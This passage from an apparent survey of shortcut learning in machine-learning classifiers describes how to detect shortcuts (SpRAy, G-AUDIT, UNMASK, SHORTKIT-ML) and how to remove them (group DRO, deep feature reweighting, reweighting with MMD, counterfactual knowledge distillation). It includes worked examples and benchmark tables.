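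Only the assumption about combinations is easy to check in the data. Makar and colleagues also assume that neither label causes the other. This is not quite true of cows, since an animal's species influences where it lives. The exception should do no harm, because the method breaks the correlation between the labels regardless of what produced it.

Other researchers decide less formally which features count as shortcuts. Delzer and Bender had a network classify ovarian follicles in microscope images as primordial or growing. Growing follicles are usually larger, but a follicle's stage depends on its layers of cells, so Delzer and Bender treated size as a shortcut feature. A laboratory that only needed a rough count might accept size as evidence.

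*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) assumes that the shortcut and all its values are known. Its example is a model that predicts occupations from biographies, with gender as the shortcut. A second language model rewrites each biography for a different gender and leaves the rest unchanged. This works only if the rewriting changes every sign of gender, including indirect ones such as the names of women's colleges, which misled Amazon's hiring tool.

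### Changed data and subgroups

The most direct test is to change the suspected feature and see whether the model's answer changes, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped the laterality markers on two X-rays. If editing the feature is impractical, researchers can sort existing examples by the feature and score each group separately, as they do with Waterbirds. They report either the worst group's accuracy or the average of the group accuracies, which gives every group equal weight. In the cow and camel example, the background rule has an overall accuracy of 90%, an average group accuracy of 50% and a worst-group accuracy of 0%.

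Tests that edit the input or compare scores between groups miss any feature that nobody thought to edit or record. The attribute-encoding test by Brown and colleagues has the same limit, since it needs a recorded attribute such as age. A model can also score low on a group because that group is harder to classify, not because the model uses a shortcut. Editing the input avoids this problem but can introduce something unfamiliar. For example, coloured patches caused errors in a skin classifier whose training images contained none.

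### Clustering heatmaps

Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) can reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected. Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced it in the paper that reported the horse tag. As Delzer and Bender describe it, the method has four steps:

1. Make a heatmap for every image. The usual technique starts from the network's output score and divides it among the units of the previous layer according to their contributions. It repeats this back to the pixels, whose values add up to the original score.
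2. Measure how similar each pair of heatmaps h_i and h_j is, with s_ij = exp(−‖h_i − h_j‖² / 2σ²). The number σ sets how quickly similarity falls as the heatmaps differ.
3. Put the similarities in a matrix S and each image's total similarity in a diagonal matrix D, then calculate L = I − D⁻¹S. The eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues give each image a short list of coordinates, and images with similar heatmaps end up close together.
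4. Divide the images into clusters by these coordinates. A person then looks at each cluster and judges whether the network had a good reason for its answers.

In one demonstration, half of the handwritten zeros were red and all other digits were white. The zeros formed two clusters, one where the network had used the colour and one where it had used the shape.

SpRAy depends on the shortcut producing a distinct pattern of heatmaps. If a network used the same shortcut for every image, there might be only one cluster, and a person would have to recognise the problem by looking at the heatmaps. Features that cover the same pixels, such as a colour tint and the tissue under it, are also hard to separate. Researchers can use heatmaps of a deeper layer instead, but they have to find a suitable layer by trial and error.

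Delzer and Bender tried SpRAy on nine versions of five datasets and got usable groups for only five of the nine, even though they knew which shortcut to look for. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they usually drew the clusters by hand on a plot. SpRAy worked best when the shortcut was the brightness of the background. Among photographs of people who were not smiling, it marked 30 as having a bold watermark, but only 6 did.

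In some of these failures, SpRAy may have found a different shortcut from the one it was meant to find. It grouped images of tissue slides by a black bar that appeared only on healthy tissue, instead of by the hospital's colour tint. It often grouped photographs of blond and dark-haired people by background colour instead of gender. Delzer and Bender suspect that the background was also correlated with the labels, but they had no record of it to check.

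### Auditing a dataset before training

Researchers can also look for shortcut opportunities before they train a classifier. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, introduced a tool called G-AUDIT that ranks the recorded attributes of a dataset by two measures. The first is utility, or how much an attribute A reveals about the label Y:

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

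Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For the cows and camels, knowing the ground reduces uncertainty about the species from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so the ground has a utility of 0.53.

The second measure, detectability, is how well a network can predict the attribute from the image. It resembles availability, but it measures whether a network can learn the attribute, not whether the network uses it over others. A network might predict grass by recognising a cow, so G-AUDIT trains one network on images of cows and another on images of camels. It does not split the data this way when the label is a result of the data, as when a network predicts death from hospital records, because comparing only patients with the same outcome can create false associations.

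Drenkow and colleagues audited the 25,331 training images of ISIC 2019, a collection of skin photographs, for the task of separating malignant from benign lesions.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
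| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the image size probably indicate which camera or clinic a photograph came from. Drenkow and colleagues resized every photograph to the same dimensions, but a network could still detect the original size. Skin colour was fairly easy to detect but did not help a network predict the label.

A utility of 0.05 is small, since a yes-or-no attribute with that utility would match an evenly split label only about 63% of the time. To estimate how much harm such an attribute could do, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark of the same utility to the images, trained a classifier on them, and tested it on images where the mark always indicated the wrong label. The AUC was about 0.2 lower. This is a worst case, because the mark was perfectly detectable and its relationship to the label was completely reversed.

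G-AUDIT can only rank attributes that someone has recorded. The audited attributes did not include rulers, a known artifact in medical images, or the coloured patches that appear only beside benign lesions in the ISIC archive. G-AUDIT could rank rulers if someone recorded which photographs contain them. It also considers attributes one at a time, so it would miss a shortcut that depends on two of them together, as the location shortcut did in the stars and moons example.

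The ranking also cannot separate a shortcut feature from a good one. In one set of intensive-care records, a missing temperature reading and the use of a ventilator were both highly detectable. The missing reading looks like an accident of record-keeping, but the use of a ventilator is reasonable evidence that a patient is very ill. Drenkow and colleagues therefore leave the final judgement to medical experts.

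### Checking whether a text classifier uses a cue

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, August 2026) described a method for text that starts with the data and then tests the model. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as a negation in the second of two sentences. Each pattern comes with a short program that returns true or false for any text. The method keeps a pattern only if it is associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another.

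The next step compares how often the classifier gives the associated label y when that label is wrong:

r_present = P(the model answers y | the cue is present and the correct label is not y)

r_absent is the corresponding rate for examples without the cue. For cows and camels, the cue could be grass and the label "cow". The background rule calls every camel on grass a cow and no camel on sand a cow, so the rates are 100% and 0%. For the animal rule, both are 15%. Unlike the score proposed by Li, Gai and Zhang, this comparison does not mistake ordinary errors for reliance on the ground.

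A higher rate with the cue present does not prove that the model uses the cue, because texts with the cue may differ in other ways. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore had the language model GPT-4o remove the cue while preserving the relationship between the sentences. The pattern's program confirmed that the cue was gone, and a second language model checked the meaning. They concluded that a classifier used a cue if removing it lowered the probability of the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop was statistically significant.

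They applied this to MNLI, the set of sentence pairs that Sagawa and colleagues had used to test whether BERT relied on words such as "never". Of the ten patterns that passed the statistical tests, BERT used nine and a related model, RoBERTa, used six. Neither model used a pattern in which the first sentence contains "always" or "every" and the second contains "never" or "no", even though this pattern was strongly correlated with the label. Its odds ratio was 10, where 1 would mean no association.

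On two collections of film reviews, the patterns were words that express an opinion. They predicted the label well, but removing them hardly changed BERT's answers, and none of the 13 testable patterns counted as a shortcut. Ravuru and Srivastava consider this the right result, since reviewers use such words to give their verdict. The result depends on the edits expressing the same verdict in other words. In an audit of 100 edits to the sentence pairs, 94 preserved the correct label.

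UNMASK misses shortcuts that cannot be written as a short true-or-false program, such as topic and writing style. When several cues occur together, the edits remove them together, so the measured effect is an upper limit on the effect of each cue. Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the first steps of UNMASK on RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected chatbot answers. In its safety section, apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161. They did not test a model there, and refusing may have been the right answer to many of those requests, so the odds ratio alone does not show that apologies are a shortcut.

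### Combining detectors

*SHORTKIT-ML* is a software package that combines more than 20 detection methods for medical images. Most of them need only the embeddings, the lists of numbers a trained network uses to represent its inputs. They check whether the embeddings contain more information about an attribute, such as sex, than the diagnosis would explain. Each method gives a score, and the package counts how many scores exceed their thresholds.

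The paper tested 12 detectors on artificial embeddings. Three of them reported a shortcut every time, even when the data contained none. Requiring at least 7 of the 12 to agree eliminated the false alarms, but it would also miss weak shortcuts. When the difference between two groups was 0.2 standard deviations, only 5 detectors reported it, including the 3 that always report one. At 0.5 standard deviations, 7 or 8 detectors reported it.

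On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, 6 to 8 of 13 detectors indicated that a network encoded the patient's sex, depending on the network. When three unreliable detectors were excluded, 3 to 5 of the remaining 10 did. This is modest evidence that the networks encode sex, but it is not evidence that they use it for a diagnosis. The package also cannot detect attributes that nobody recorded, and if its detectors share a weakness, agreement between them does not correct for it.

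### Removing a known shortcut

Once researchers know the shortcut feature, they can divide the training data into groups by label and feature, such as cows on sand. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), the method that Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss:

minimise over θ: max over g of [ L_g(θ) + C / √n_g ]

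Here θ is the network's weights, L_g is the average loss in group g, n_g is the group's size and C is a constant that the user chooses. The second term gives small groups extra weight, since networks usually do worse on new examples from them. With C = 1, this term adds 0.45 to the loss of a group of 5 examples and 0.15 to that of a group of 45. In practice, the algorithm updates the network on all groups at every step but gives more weight to those with high losses so far.

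Group DRO can fail when a large network memorises its training examples. If the network has memorised the five cows on sand and the five camels on grass, no group has a high training loss, and group DRO has almost nothing left to improve. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined group DRO with a strong penalty on large weights and stopped training early.

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) assumes that an ordinarily trained network already extracts the animal's shape but gives it too little weight. Researchers train the network as usual, then retrain only the last layer on a set with the same number of examples from each group. This is quick, but the smallest group limits the size of the set. The invented training data would allow only 20 photographs, 5 from each group. The method's developers recommend retraining on photographs the network has not seen.

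Makar and colleagues keep all the data but reweight it. An example with label y and auxiliary label v gets the weight

u(y, v) = P(y) P(v) / P(y, v)

which is the frequency its group would have if label and background were unrelated, divided by its actual frequency. For a cow on grass this is 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.45, or 0.56. For a cow on sand it is 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05, or 5.

| Group | Photographs | Weight of each | Total weight |
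|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 45 | 0.56 | 25 |
| Cows on sand | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Camels on grass | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Camels on sand | 45 | 0.56 | 25 |

The weighted data are balanced, so the background rule is right only 50% of the time, while the animal rule is still right 85% of the time. Before weighting, the background rule had the lower cross-entropy loss, at 0.33 compared with 0.42 for the animal rule. With the weights, the background rule's loss is 1.20 if it keeps its old confidence and 0.69 if its confidence is reset to minimise the loss, while the animal rule's loss is still 0.42. Training should now favour the animal rule.

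Weighting has a price, because half of the total weight rests on ten photographs. By a standard formula, the 100 weighted photographs are worth only about 36 equally weighted ones, so chance peculiarities of those ten have a large influence. To limit this, Makar and colleagues add a penalty:

minimise Σ u_i ℓ(h(φ(x_i)), y_i) + α × MMD²

Here φ(x) is the network's internal representation of an image, h turns it into an answer, ℓ is the loss and α sets the strength of the penalty. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how much the representations of photographs on grass differ from those on sand, and is zero when the two distributions are identical.

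The penalty works properly only with the weights. In the unweighted data, most photographs on grass show cows, so making the two sets of representations alike would also erase information about the species. In the weighted data, cows make up half of the weight on each background, so the network can discard information about the ground and keep information about the animal. Makar and colleagues proved that for some simple models the penalty reduces the risk of overfitting without adding bias. They report that using the penalty and weights together also took less data than ordinary remedies for overfitting, even where there was no shortcut.

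Reweighting the training examples would not work if all the cows stood on grass, because calculating the weight for a cow on sand would require dividing by zero. Successfully removing a shortcut can also lower accuracy on the usual test, which makes it look like a failure. A classifier that switched from relying on the background to relying on the animal would fall from 90% to 85% accuracy on photographs like those in the training set.

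### Making the missing examples

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) creates examples that are missing from the training data. A generative model alters each training image just enough to change the classifier's prediction. A teacher, either a human expert or another model, then decides whether the correct label has changed too.

Suppose the classifier relies on the ground. The smallest change that turns its answer from "cow" to "camel" may be to replace the grass with sand. The teacher still labels the altered picture "cow", so researchers add it to the training data with that label. If the change had instead turned the cow into a camel, the teacher would also have answered "camel", and researchers would have discarded the picture. They then retrain the classifier on the expanded data and can repeat the process.

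CFKD needs no group labels, and it can work even when every cow in the data stands on grass. It can miss a shortcut the generator cannot depict or one the teacher also relies on. It also requires a lot of resources, and in specialised fields it can be hard to tell whether the altered images are realistic.

### A comparison of removal methods

Delzer and Bender published a reproducibility study in April 2026 that compared these methods, apart from the one by Makar and colleagues, under difficult conditions. They used five datasets:

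| Dataset | Task | Shortcut feature |
|---|---|---|
| Squares (artificial) | Is the small square dark or bright? | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Is the person smiling? | Boldness of an added watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Is the person blond? | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Does the tissue contain cancer? | Colour tint of the hospital's slides |
| Follicles | Is the follicle primordial or growing? | Size of the follicle |

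They made two versions of each of the first four. In the symmetric version, 98% of one class had one value of the shortcut feature and 98% of the other class had the opposite value. In the asymmetric version, one class was split evenly between the two values and the other was split 98% to 2%. Each version had 800 training images and 200 validation images, so the smallest groups had 8 training images and 2 validation images. They left the 1,507 follicle images unchanged; size matched the stage in 82% of them.

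For each version they trained ResNet-18 in the ordinary way and then tried to correct it. They tested DFR, group DRO, CFKD and two other methods, which look for a direction in the network's internal features corresponding to the shortcut. P-ClArC removes that direction from every image's representation, and RR-ClArC penalises the network for being sensitive to it. Delzer and Bender class these two methods and CFKD as explanation-based because they build on techniques for explaining a model's decisions.

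The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent on test images. All methods except CFKD received the true group labels.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8 | 88.3 | 53.6 | 37.3 | 50.3 | 4.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0 | 78.0 | 81.0 | 63.0 | 58.8 | 50.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3 | 51.2 | 32.6 | 27.6 | 4.8 | 34.1 |
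| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0 | 84.4 | 65.4 | 14.3 | 42.7 | 1.5 |
| Blond, symmetric | 38.2 | 52.1 | 55.8 | 38.8 | 39.4 | 35.8 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 40.6 | 67.9 | 66.1 | 55.8 | 43.0 | 41.8 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2 | 45.9 | 68.7 | 62.6 | 53.9 | 23.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1 | 36.2 | 54.9 | 65.3 | 75.6 | 60.5 |
| Follicles | 48.1 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 70.8 |
| Mean | 22.3 | 63.4 | 60.5 | 47.9 | 48.4 | 35.8 |

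Ordinary validation would not have revealed the problem, because the uncorrected network for the symmetric tissue slides scored 99.0% on its validation images but 9.2% on its worst test group.

Delzer and Bender conclude that explanation-based methods generally did better, and that CFKD did so most consistently. CFKD had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine versions. On worst-group accuracy, though, only CFKD and RR-ClArC had an advantage, since P-ClArC did no better on average than group DRO. CFKD also lowered worst-group accuracy on the asymmetric tissue slides, and Delzer and Bender could not find out why.

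CFKD had an important advantage in the comparison because its teacher, a stand-in for a human expert, was a network trained on a balanced version of the data. The other methods had group labels but no such source of correct answers. Bender is also the first author of the paper that introduced CFKD.

DFR, by contrast, was at a disadvantage because Delzer and Bender, to give every method the same data, retrained the last layer on images already used to train the network. On most datasets there were only 32 of these images, and the network already classified nearly all of them correctly, so there was little left to learn. DFR did best on the follicles, where it had 93 images per group. Group DRO usually trains a network from the start, but here it was used to correct one that had already learned the shortcut.

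Missing group labels also caused problems. When the researchers replaced the true groups with ones found by SpRAy, RR-ClArC's worst-group accuracy on the symmetric smiling data fell from 32.6% to 12.6%, while Group DRO's rose from 4.8% to 40.8%. Worse labels should not help, so the rise suggests that chance strongly influenced which version of a network they selected.

The settings for every method except CFKD were chosen by average group accuracy on the validation images. In every dataset except the follicles, the smallest validation groups had two images each. A network that is right half the time on such a group has a 1 in 4 chance of getting both images right, and a 1 in 16 chance of a perfect score on two such groups. Among 20 such independent networks, at least one would probably get all four images right. On the follicles with SpRAy's labels, choosing among the 20 leading versions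 of RR-ClArC by validation score worked no better than choosing at random. Methods with fewer settings to choose, such as group DRO, were less affected by this problem.

### When ordinary training does as well

Delzer and Bender cite several larger benchmarks in which ordinary training sometimes matched or beat the special methods. These findings can be reconciled with Delzer and Bender's own, because they chose datasets with one strong, known shortcut and tested whether a network still worked without it. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* reported that many popular benchmarks instead leave the harmful correlation in place. On those benchmarks, a method that removes the shortcut only loses a useful cue.

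How well a removal method works also depends on the type of data. Ravuru and Srivastava tried several methods on text, using the patterns from UNMASK as group labels instead of labelling by hand. On CivilComments, where a model classifies online comments as toxic or not, retraining the last layer raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%. An earlier study with hand-labelled groups had reached 70.1%. On the sentence pairs from MNLI, the same method did no better than ordinary training for RoBERTa and lowered BERT's accuracy by 3.4 points. Ravuru and Srivastava think retraining the last layer alone could not correct for cues that depend on sentence structure.

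Switching to a different pretrained model sometimes improved accuracy more than any removal method did. On HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which shared words are a misleading cue, the best removal method raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0%, while RoBERTa scored 74.5% with ordinary training. But on the online comments, RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy with ordinary training was 55.7%, about 3 points below BERT's.
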